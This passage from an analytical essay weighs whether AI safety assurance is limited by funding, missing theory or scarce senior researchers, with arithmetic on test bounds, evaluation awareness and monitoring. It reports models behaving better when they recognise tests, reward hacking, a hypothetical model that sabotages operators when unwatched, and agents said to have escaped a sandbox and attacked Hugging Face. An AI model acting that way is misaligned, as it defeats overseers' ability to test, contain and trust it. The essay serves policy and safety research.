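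An outside group with a grant still can't study a withdrawn model unless the developer keeps it running, or at least keeps a copy and lets the group use it. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require much more access, with external auditors working on site, examining the model's internals and able to train it further, from the start of its development. The developer would have to provide staff time and computing, and probably some extra security. The expense fits the view that too little money goes to assurance, but only the developer can decide to pay it unless the law requires it.

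### Tests that models outgrow

Developers and evaluators also have to keep replacing their tests. METR released a test suite in January and, in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, already called it nearly saturated, meaning that the newest models could do almost all of it. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), which followed in April, reports in its subtitle that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. METR funded that project and developed it with Epoch AI. Both are nonprofits, which is some support for the claim that developers don't pay for enough of this work.

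Timing people on tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. In METR's January figures, the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. If that continued for a year, evaluators would need tasks about 17 times as long, and timing people on the same number of tasks would cost about 17 times as much. On the slower trend of one doubling every seven months, the cost would rise about threefold.

A rich company could pay either bill for a while, but calendar time is a bigger problem. At the faster rate, the tasks would grow within a year from 160 hours to about 2,700, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person. The developer would probably have replaced the model before anyone finished the task, so no budget would make that method work. Evaluators would need a different way to measure very capable models, and it isn't obvious that they know one.

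### A kernel with a known method

The history of the seL4 kernel is better evidence that a known idea can go unrealised for lack of labour. A kernel is the central part of an operating system, and a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. Researchers proved mathematically that seL4's code meets its specification. Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, traces the basic idea to the 1970s, about three decades before his team completed the proof.

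The research group Trustworthy Systems reports that its seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The team wrote about 200,000 lines of computer-checked proof to verify 7,500 of the C lines, or roughly 27 lines of proof per line of code. Design, documentation, implementation and proof took about 25 person-years. The group thinks a similar project would now take fewer than 10.

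This project was not hugely expensive. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of designing, writing and proving the kernel at less than $400 a line, or under $3.5 million for 8,700 lines, excluding one-off spending on tools and reusable proofs. That is only two to three times the cost per line of a similar kernel built without a proof in a similar university setting.

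The first effort took 25 person-years rather than 10 partly because much of it went into new research and tools. The team also relied on proof-checking software that had improved greatly since the 1970s. Money paid for some of the missing ideas as well as the labour, which helps the case for funding but makes seL4 a weaker example of an idea that needed only labour.

The proof also rests on assumptions. It first assumed that the hardware, assembly code, boot code and compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) were correct, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *seL4*. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on supported processor types. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says faults could still remain in the assembly code, the boot code and the code that manages the processor's fast memory. The proofs about information leaks do not cover timing channels,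 through which a program can learn secrets from how long operations take.

When a verified kernel changes, its proof must change too. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) described its proof as the only one of that scale kept current as the system evolved. An AI developer could pay for similar proofs about the software that confines its agents, because engineers can specify what that software must prevent. Nobody has specified "will not sabotage" for the model itself in a form that a proof could use.

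### How far the list goes

The costs in these examples are small beside the budget that Bengio and colleagues wanted. Ten projects like the TasteVal comparison, ten sets of 160-hour timings at the higher rate and ten kernels like seL4 would cost about $52 million in total. A third of Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be about $2 billion, so the work with good cost estimates would use only a few percent of it. Large audits could use much more because they need many specially trained models. People who hold this view have good grounds for saying that some useful work lacks money, but they have not shown that there is enough specified work to use a third of the industry's research budget.

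A more serious objection is that all this work would improve existing measurements without supporting the claim a safety case needs. Better timings show more precisely what a model can do, which helps a developer argue that the model is too weak to cause harm, but that argument fails as models improve. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that capability tests can reveal a danger but cannot reliably rule one out. Kwa wished that METR had human times for all its tasks, but expected METR to move to a different kind of safety case before it got them.

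The claim that a model would not attempt sabotage is harder to support. In its progress report, METR says that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better in tests. One remedy is to build simulations realistic enough to fool them, but METR says it is unclear whether this is feasible. A bigger grant would let METR try, but the attempt might fail.

Supporters can reply that large bodies of measurement have often come before theory. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's decades of records of the planets' positions, and Newton explained the laws much later. METR's time-horizon trend is a small modern example. No theory had predicted that the time horizon would double every seven months. METR found the pattern by paying people to do tasks and comparing their results with those of models of different ages. When METR changed the tasks, the long-run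 doubling time stayed at about 196 days, although the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

This argument is a good reason to fund measurements whose eventual use isn't yet clear. It is a weaker reason to expect those measurements to provide assurance, because a model, unlike a planet, may behave differently when it is being observed. A thousand tests that a model recognises may teach researchers a lot about how it behaves in tests but little about how it behaves elsewhere. The argument is strongest for measurements the model can't easily influence, or for records of what it does in ordinary use.

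The view that money and compute are the limit could be tested if a developer or a government paid for the whole list, including timed long tasks, large audits, repeated experiments and full access for outsiders. Before the work began, independent reviewers would write down the strongest claim about sabotage they could accept and the results that would lead them to accept a stronger one. If the work was finished and went well, but the reviewers still could not accept a stronger claim, that would count heavily against the view, because the money would have improved the measurements without improving assurance. If much of the money went unspent because nobody suitable would take the jobs, that would also count against the view, but it would suggest a shortage of people.

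## The case that missing ideas are the limit

People who think the field lacks ideas would expect that experiment to produce better measurements but still leave reviewers unable to accept a stronger claim. They argue that a test result can be used to predict later behaviour only if a theory connects the two, and that nobody has such a theory for today's AI models.

### Crash tests and benchmarks

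Stanovsky and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, start from two kinds of product that regulators test successfully. The US standard for protecting people in car crashes relies mainly on tests at 35 miles an hour, yet regulators can also draw conclusions about slower crashes because of Newton's second law:

force = mass × acceleration

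When a car hits a wall at a lower speed, it decelerates less, so the force on it is smaller. If it protects its passengers at 35 miles an hour, it should also protect them at 20. Doctors similarly set many drug doses by body weight, because they have biological reasons to think weight affects how the body takes up a drug. Trial results from patients of one weight therefore apply to later patients of about the same weight. In both cases, people also use the theory to choose what to test.

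No such theory covers deep-learning models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model predicts well, and the model can rely on any pattern in the data that helps. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that tended to answer yes to any question containing the words "Do you see a", and others that labelled every sports picture as tennis.

Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tries six requests, and the toy handles all of them correctly. But every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, so the toy may simply be refusing anything with "help" in it. If so, it would give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using that word. A bigger test would expose this shortcut, but developers can keep adjusting a model until it passes the bigger test too. If each of 20 versions had a 5 percent chance of passing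 by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that it is currently impossible to know whether a benchmark, however large, indicates future behaviour. That seems too strong. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a random sample, without a theory of why people vote as they do. A regulator could likewise check the toy's answers in a random sample of real conversations. But without a theory, the regulator can't extend the result to conversations unlike those in the sample.

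### How many trials a bound needs

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure. This is the 3/n rule used to calculate the thirty million years mentioned earlier. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total. Short records of success are much weaker evidence than they seem. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. If the launches are treated as independent trials, nine successes are compatible with a failure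 rate as high as 28 percent.

Critical flight software is allowed around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made this point in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. If each copy cost a dollar an hour to run, the test would cost $3 billion, about half of what Anthropic appears to have spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. So money can buy the trials, at least for failures that a single copy can produce on its own. Testing for harm that arises only when thousands of copies work together requires running the whole group, and each run counts as one trial.

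The formula also requires independent trials. If a developer runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent runs would. The bound is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Writing more scenarios also costs money, so this is still mostly a budget problem.

Coverage is harder to buy. Let q be the share of real situations that are unlike anything in the test. The trials give no information about those situations, so in the worst case the model fails in all of them:

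upper bound = (1 − q) × 3/n + q

| Trials without a failure | Bound if the tests cover everything | Bound if they miss 1 situation in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 910 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the tests miss one situation in a thousand, running 3 million trials instead of 30,000 barely improves the worst-case estimate of the failure rate. That estimate assumes the model fails in every missed situation, which is pessimistic, since a model will usually cope with something new. But a developer needs a reason to expect this, and it would have to come from some understanding of how the model applies its training to new conditions.

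Gaps in test coverage turn up in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. This was a good way to find what the tests had missed, and it needed no new theory. But the failures also show that the original tests were unrepresentative when OpenAI first relied on them, and nobody could have said by how much.

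### When a model recognises the test

The arithmetic is also less reliable when models recognise tests and behave better in them, a tendency METR described. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and how much it affects the arithmetic depends on which tests the model recognises.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. If the rest are a fair sample of real use, 30,000 trials contain 3,000 informative ones, and the bound on its failure rate weakens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Ten times the budget would restore it. But the model is unlikely to recognise tests at random. For example, a scenario in which an assistant finds its operator's unguarded passwords is a good test of sabotage, but it is also easy to recognise as a test. If the model recognises every scenario of that kind, running more of them won't show how it would behave in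 a real one, even if it mistakes many ordinary coding tests for real work.

A developer therefore has to measure test recognition separately for each kind of scenario. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI now recommends tracking whether models recognise tests, with specific thresholds that block further progress. The simplest measure counts how often a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, which misses any suspicions the model doesn't write down. A falling count could mean that the scenarios have become more realistic or that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicions. Training that penalises such remarks would make the count useless.

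Researchers can also ask a model whether a conversation is a test, and compare its answers for real and artificial conversations. This measures whether the model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether it acts on the difference unprompted. More money would make either measurement more precise, but a regulator would need to know how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers must compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in situations it believes are real.

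### The assumptions behind an evaluation

Test recognition is only one way a clean evaluation can mislead. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list ten assumptions that must hold before evaluations can show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify the assumptions.

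Three of the ten concern existing models. Evaluators have to think of every relevant route to harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and draw out the model's full ability. A proxy task works only if a model that fails it must also fail at the dangerous task. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can write a program that breaks into a company's network. A model that fails could still talk an employee into handing over a password, so failing the test doesn't show that the model can't break in.

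The other seven concern future models. Developers plan to watch for precursor capabilities, which are less dangerous abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. That plan works only if the precursor appears first, and early enough for them to stop. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with hidden back doors, but they know of no rigorous way to show that one capability must precede another.

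The table merges the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart treat as nearly the same for existing and future models. They do not discuss budgets, so the last column is an inference.

| Assumption | Barnett and Thiergart's judgement | What more spending could check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm in existing models | Perhaps justifiable for human misuse, much harder for a model acting alone | Experts could search for more routes, but not show the list is complete |
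| Evaluators have considered the routes open to future models | Not yet justifiable for misuse, not feasible for a model acting alone | Very little |
| Failing a proxy task means failing the real one | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, unclear for a model acting alone | Comparisons of proxies with more realistic tasks |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, unclear for a model acting alone | More attempts and extra training, though a model might still hold back |
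| Precursors must come before dangerous capabilities | No rigorous justification at present | The order in past models, but not whether it must hold |
| The gap is long enough to stop in | No robust justification | More frequent tests, but not whether a gap exists |
| Evaluators track everything that raises capability | May be feasible if developers report honestly | Most of it |
| Forecasts of capability are accurate | No track record in 2024 | Part of it, but a record takes time |

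Funding would help most where the threat is a person misusing the model, because evaluators can hire people with the relevant skills and give them better access to the model than a criminal would have. If skilled biologists with an unrestricted model can't do something, less skilled people with a restricted one probably can't either. The sabotage claim is harder to assess because it concerns a model acting on its own. Evaluators have no comparable group to hire for this, since the model might find routes that no human would think of.

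### What exactly is missing

"Missing ideas" can become an excuse for vagueness, so it helps to say what each idea would let a developer do.

A theory of how training generalises would let a developer predict, from the training data and method, how a model will behave in conditions it never met in training. Researchers could test such a theory by writing down predictions and then creating the conditions. At present, they mostly learn how a model behaves in new conditions after it has met them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds in *An Alien Mind* that there is still no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises and that one is unlikely soon without help from stronger AI, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese article on the essay, *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging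 Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the article, training had instilled a rule against deceiving people, which the agents kept to, but not a related restraint against breaking into computer systems, which they did readily.

The same article describes two ways of teaching a model to behave well and the weakness of each. Rewarding good behaviour in training works in situations like those the training covered but can fail in others. Relying on the good conduct a model absorbs from human writing fails when the model is trained hard enough on difficult problems, because it learns to reason its way around its principles. If that account is right, developers have no theory that predicts when either method will work.

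A provable specification of harm would let engineers formally verify the model's conduct, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. Some limits, such as "no data leaves this cluster", are easy to specify, but sabotage is not. An agent that deletes a failing test from a program may be tidying up or hiding a fault, and the edit can be identical in both cases. A definition of sabotage would have to refer to the model's aims or to the later consequences, and mathematicians have no agreed way to write down either.

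Even a property that is easy to specify may be hard to prove. Stanovsky and colleagues note that checking whether a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter, for every possible input, is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because checking arbitrary computer programs is harder still, with no method that can settle every case, yet engineers have proved important facts about particular programs that they wrote with proof in mind. The real obstacle is closer to the fact that nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that way.

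The third gap is the lack of a way to tell a well-behaved model from one that only appears so. Imagine two models that have given the same answers in every test so far, although one of them would sabotage its operator if it were sure nobody was watching. Auditors can't use those answers to tell the two apart. They need tests that the bad model can't recognise, or evidence that doesn't depend on its choices, such as what happens inside the network. Interpretability researchers have spent large budgets trying to provide that internal evidence, and their results need separate discussion.

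The developers concede much of this. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was "not yet obvious" how a safety case could rule out certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. Two years later, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. These admissions are some evidence because they are commercially awkward. But Pachocki was arguing for slower development, and the problems he describes could be unsolved for lack of either money or ideas.

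### Which of OpenAI's guidelines have a working method

OpenAI's September text on safety cases for training runs turns the aspiration into a list of practices, grouped under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. It would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. The guidelines cover only this training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

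Engineers already know how to do much of the list. The Indian Express describes storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them, alerting on-call staff, and automatically pausing a run before it does harm. An outside reviewer could check each of these by inspection. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders. This is easy to arrange and removes an obvious incentive for the model to disguise its thoughts, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning accurately describes what the model is doing.

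Containment has a working method with a known weakness. In its November account, OpenAI describes nested barriers around training, including virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. The claim that they can't is testable, and a bigger budget would pay for more attempts. But their failure is weaker evidence that a more capable model would also fail, so a company has to repeat the tests for each more capable model. OpenAI took the Hugging Face incident as a reason not to rely on sandboxing alone.

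Monitoring is expensive, but a large developer can afford to widen it. OpenAI checks activity inside the model as it produces each piece of text, passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. The guidelines also call for high recall, meaning that the monitors should catch nearly all misaligned actions, which is harder to show. As with audits for hidden goals, a developer can measure the catch rate on cases it has planted, but not on kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

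The remaining items are directly limited by missing ideas. OpenAI recommends not rewarding "reward hacks", in which a model gets credit for a task by an unintended route. Graders can penalise the hacks they detect, but without a theory of generalisation the developer can't tell whether the model has learned to do honest work or just to avoid those hacks. Thresholds on test recognition have the same problem, since they are only as reliable as the method used to measure it.

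### Research that has to happen in order

Another argument is that adding people can't speed up some of the work. Barnett and Thiergart's last assumption is the clearest example. Evaluators could earn trust in their forecasts by predicting the capabilities of successive generations of models, but they have to wait for the next generation to check each prediction. If a new generation arrives every six months, checking ten predictions takes five years. Even if all ten were correct, evaluators could only conclude with 95 percent confidence that the method is right at least 74 percent of the time. Barnett and Thiergart add that there may not be many generations left before models become dangerous.

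Programmers know a general form of this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work must happen in order and N teams divide the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 40 percent of the work must be done in sequence, ten teams finish 2.2 times as fast as one, and no number of teams can finish more than 2.5 times as fast. Nobody has measured this share for assurance research. It is probably high for theory, where one person's failed explanation suggests the next experiment, and low for measuring how long experts take to complete tasks.

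Money can still shorten a search when nobody knows which approach will work. If a field has ten candidate approaches, each takes a year to try, and one of them is right, a single team needs five and a half years on average to find it, while ten teams working in parallel need one. Developers could also train dozens of families of small models and test a forecasting method on all of them at once. That would be a real improvement on having no record, but it would not show whether the method still works at the scale where the dangerous capabilities appear. Developers can only test that on the next large model.

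Unlike more grants, slowing the release of new models would give this sort of research more calendar time. Mint reports that Pachocki said he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become more common until there are shared safety standards.

### Products approved without a full theory

One objection is that regulators don't wait for complete understanding. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how the drugs work. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps without anyone knowing why, provided that future patients resemble those in the trial. Flight software is an even better example, because authorities certified the aircraft without anyone running the 340,000-year test. They relied largely on evidence about how engineers had designed, reviewed and tested the code.

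Stanovsky and colleagues expected the objection. They claim that regulation needs the best theory available, not a perfect one. When a drug or a car causes harm, they say, scientists correct the theory and regulators change the tests. Their example is thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, after which the US regulator demanded stricter trials and proof of both safety and efficacy. They argue that deep learning has no theory to correct.

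The thalidomide case arguably supports the other side more. Biologists didn't identify a main protein through which the drug does its damage until 2010, about half a century after the disaster. By then, regulators had long required tests for birth defects, because they knew which harm to look for without knowing its cause. AI developers can respond to incidents in the same way, as OpenAI did when it built new tests from the failures of its long-running model.

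The comparison with medicine is less reassuring in two respects. Human bodies change little over decades, so a trial result stays useful, whereas developers replace their models every few months. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and respond to that, which a drug can't do. The medical approach still looks workable for harms that a model causes by plain error, such as bad medical advice, and a theory would be welcome there but not essential. But the approach depends on a random sample, which may not be available when the harm is sabotage by a model that recognises tests.

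### Claims small enough to check

Supporters of assurance also point out that a safety case covers only a stated setting and that Buhl and colleagues ask only for a system that is "safe enough", so the claim is narrower and needs less theory to support it.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors include a practical trial of the idea. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

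The claim about internal use avoids a large part of the sampling problem, because the records come from real work instead of invented scenarios. If the monitors catch a share d of all attempts and flag none in n tasks, the bound becomes:

3 / (d × n)

With 300,000 tasks and monitors that catch half of all attempts, the rate of attempts is below about 1 in 50,000. That would be useful to a regulator, and establishing it for that model in that use requires no theory of generalisation. The weak point is d, the share of attempts that monitors catch. Apollo will have to estimate it from subversion that somebody has planted or provoked, and a model that hides its reasoning well would lower it without anyone noticing. So the bounded claim removes the need for two of the missing ideas, but it still requires a way to recognise a model that only appears well behaved. Readers may also not see all the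 evidence, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Bounded claims also depend on keeping the model within the bounds. During training, OpenAI can cut a model off from the internet and rely mostly on containment and monitoring. As a model gains wider access in deployment, the company says, alignment matters more, and alignment is the part with the weakest evidence. A regulator who accepted only bounded claims might be able to approve training in a sealed cluster years before approving an agent with an employee's access to the company's systems.

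## The case that experienced researchers are the limit

Even when a claim is small enough to check, someone has to choose it, design the test, supervise the people who run it and notice when a clean result means less than it seems to. Some people in AI safety think assurance mainly lacks researchers experienced enough to do this. They think money is already plentiful, or soon will be, and that new ideas will come when more people can judge where to look for them. If they are right, we would expect employers to have plenty of capable applicants for junior posts but very few for senior ones, and extra money to go unspent or into higher salaries.

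### Many beginners and few supervisors

In late April 2026, a newcomer to AI safety reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. The review suggested that research fellowships, the usual way in, were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, even though many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. By comparison, roughly 600 people did technical safety research in 2025. It also suggested that employers struggled to find senior researchers who could supervise these graduates, and that research managers seemed especially scarce.

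Interviews with hiring managers suggest that the shortage of experienced researchers perpetuates itself. An organisation with nobody free to supervise will hire only juniors who need hardly any supervision, so many able beginners never get the experience that would make them senior. Security specialists are also in demand. In nearly half of their vacancies on one large job board, laboratories asked for security skills. This matters for a mandate because developers need these specialists to contain models during training.

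Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. MATS, a prestigious fellowship programme, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. At that rate, 2,000 fellows would add 1,600 people to a field that had about 1,100 technical and non-technical workers in 2025. Growth that fast seems unlikely, so many fellows probably attend more than one programme or never find a job in the field. The review also relies heavily on material from a few organisations, including MATS, and contains little about what governance groups need.

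### The applicants who find no post

In 2023, however, the founder of a new research organisation argued that the field was short of organisations rather than people. The founder guessed that there was 2 to 20 times as much talent as there were places for it, based on their own hiring round and the people other groups had turned away. They admitted that they were biased and had no solid method for the estimate.

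The lower figure in that range counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher figure adds those who could contribute within six months if they had decent mentoring. So nine tenths of the people in the higher figure might need the supervisors employers can't find.

The founder answered that every senior person started as a junior one, and that people with management experience from elsewhere can mentor early on. A new group could spend its first year repeating other researchers' work and develop its own ideas later. That plan suits assurance better than it suits most other research, because a regulator needs independent groups to repeat a developer's tests, and repeating a test takes less judgement than inventing one.

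Grantmakers' experience is also mixed. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applicants when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more, many from groups growing beyond what the fund could support. But Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, reported that his team found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start when it looked for what it was missing. The post covers policy, education and other charities as well as research, so both accounts could be right. If so, good projects were scarcer in technical work, where most assurance methods would have to come from.

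### How scarcity turns money into pay

When employers compete for a fixed number of people, a bigger budget mostly raises salaries. The standard evidence is Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which studied US government research spending using the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so Goolsbee expected wages to absorb a significant share of any increase in spending.

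He found that government spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Postrel in *rerouting the pork barrel*, wages showed no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. This contrast makes it less likely that pay was simply rising for all engineers.

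Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, a programme that appeared to produce $100 million worth of extra research actually produced about $67 million to $77 million worth. This is a substantial loss, but most of the money still bought research.

A mandate could do worse, because it might multiply the assurance budget several times within a few years. Suppose a one percent rise in pay brings in ε percent more suitable people, and the whole budget goes on salaries. Then:

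number of people ∝ budget^(ε/(1 + ε))

If the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay (ε) is 0.5, ten times the budget pays for only 2.2 times as many people, at 4.6 times the salary. If ε is 2, it pays for 4.6 times as many people at 2.2 times the salary. Nobody has measured ε for assurance research. It is probably low for people who can already lead a team, and higher over several years as others train for the work.

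Goolsbee argued that public research funding crowds out private invention because employers who receive none of the new money still have to pay the higher wages. An assurance mandate would probably hurt outside evaluators and the regulator in the same way, since a developer with a valuable model waiting for approval can outbid both for the people best able to check its safety case. Independent review would then weaken even as spending on assurance rose, unless the law also funded reviewers.

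Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, framed the policy choice as whether to support demand for researchers or their supply. A legal duty to show that AI systems are safe increases demand for researchers. Fellowships, university posts and paid time for supervisors increase supply, but only after a delay.

### How long it takes to train a supervisor

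The length of the delay is easy to estimate if the past is a guide. The September 2025 headcount put the growth of technical safety staff at 21 percent a year. At that rate, the time needed to grow tenfold is:

ln 10 / ln 1.21 ≈ 12 years

If the growth rate can't change, a field with a hundred times the budget would still need twelve years. The estimate depends on the data used, though. The headcount author's totals alone, about 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025, give a growth rate of 26 percent a year and a wait of ten years.

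The 21 percent is also a record of what happened at past budgets, and a simple model shows what could change it. Let S be the number of people able to supervise. Each takes on m trainees a year who will stay and become supervisors themselves, which takes L years:

S(this year) = S(last year) + m × S(L years ago)

The table gives the steady growth rate for some invented values, ignoring anyone who leaves.

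| Trainees per supervisor per year (m) | Years to become a supervisor (L) | Growth a year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 22% | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 32% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 30% | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 47% | 6 |

Money can affect both values. A laboratory could free its senior staff from other duties so that each can take on twice as many trainees, and it could recruit people who already manage teams elsewhere and only need to learn the subject. But even in the most favourable row, a tenfold increase takes six years, which is slow compared with AI development. Doubling the number of trainees per supervisor might also leave each trainee with too little attention, so that fewer become good supervisors.

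### What a mandate could change

A mandate has an advantage over grants because the developers it binds already employ many experienced researchers. Two percent of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300 would be 106 people, close to the 126 that a field of 600 gains in a year at 21 percent growth. A one-time transfer that doubled the number of technical safety staff would equal 3.6 years of growth at that rate.

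Higher pay alone would probably not move capability researchers into assurance. They are already very well paid, and some would expect to give up status or interesting work by moving. A rule that stops a release until the safety evidence is good enough would give managers a reason to assign strong people to producing that evidence. It would also slow capability research a little, so assurance would have less to catch up with.

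After a short introduction to safety work, someone who has run large training experiments could train a hundred models with hidden goals for an audit, or build the monitoring for a training run. Judging whether the audit supports a claim about a more capable model is harder, and nobody has shown that success in capability research predicts skill at this. The 2023 call for new organisations also mentioned people at ordinary technology companies who would move to a safety organisation but wouldn't risk working alone on a grant. A mandate that created stable jobs would help them switch.

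Transfers do little for outside reviewers. The senior people would remain employees of the company whose model they assess, and they would take most of what they learned about its systems to their next internal project. A law could require secondments to the regulator, but the companies would choose whom to lend.

### The money from share sales

The next few years will partly test whether people are scarcer than money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, forecast in September that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He described the forecast as dependent on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. It covers giving of every kind, and he didn't say how much would go to AI safety.

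Half of the condition was met on 19 November, when Anthropic went public. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the seven founders together hold about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

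The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would be about $120 billion. The pledges aren't legally binding, and most of the wealth is still in shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold just over 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, that comes to about $1.9 billion before tax.

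Few people can spend such sums well. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. In 2025, three grant investigators at Coefficient Giving handled more than $140 million for technical safety, or about $47 million each. At that rate, 60 people could give away about $2.8 billion a year and would need about 43 years to spend $120 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money might take years to spend.

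Coefficient Giving's growth suggests that grantmakers were scarcer than good projects, at least until recently. Its technical team tripled in about a year while its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and its staff judged that the results per dollar stayed about the same. However, they were assessing their own grants, before most of the grants could have produced anything. The organisation has since run short of good proposals too. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, but closed one call for proposals so that its staff could look for founders, because good applications had not arrived for many critical gaps.

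The money may also run out before the training it pays for is finished. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading laboratories are to lose 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude but would have guessed higher. If the chance stays at 10 percent every two years, it is about 23 percent over a five-year training period. Chen suspects that several of the largest donors also depend on AI valuations, so their grants could shrink at the same time. In 2022, people left jobs to do safety work on the promise of money from the exchange FTX, which collapsed within months.

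Funding is another problem for reviewers. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI asked to examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Stan argues that if AI fortunes pay for independent scrutiny, the amount of scrutiny will depend on how well AI companies are doing.

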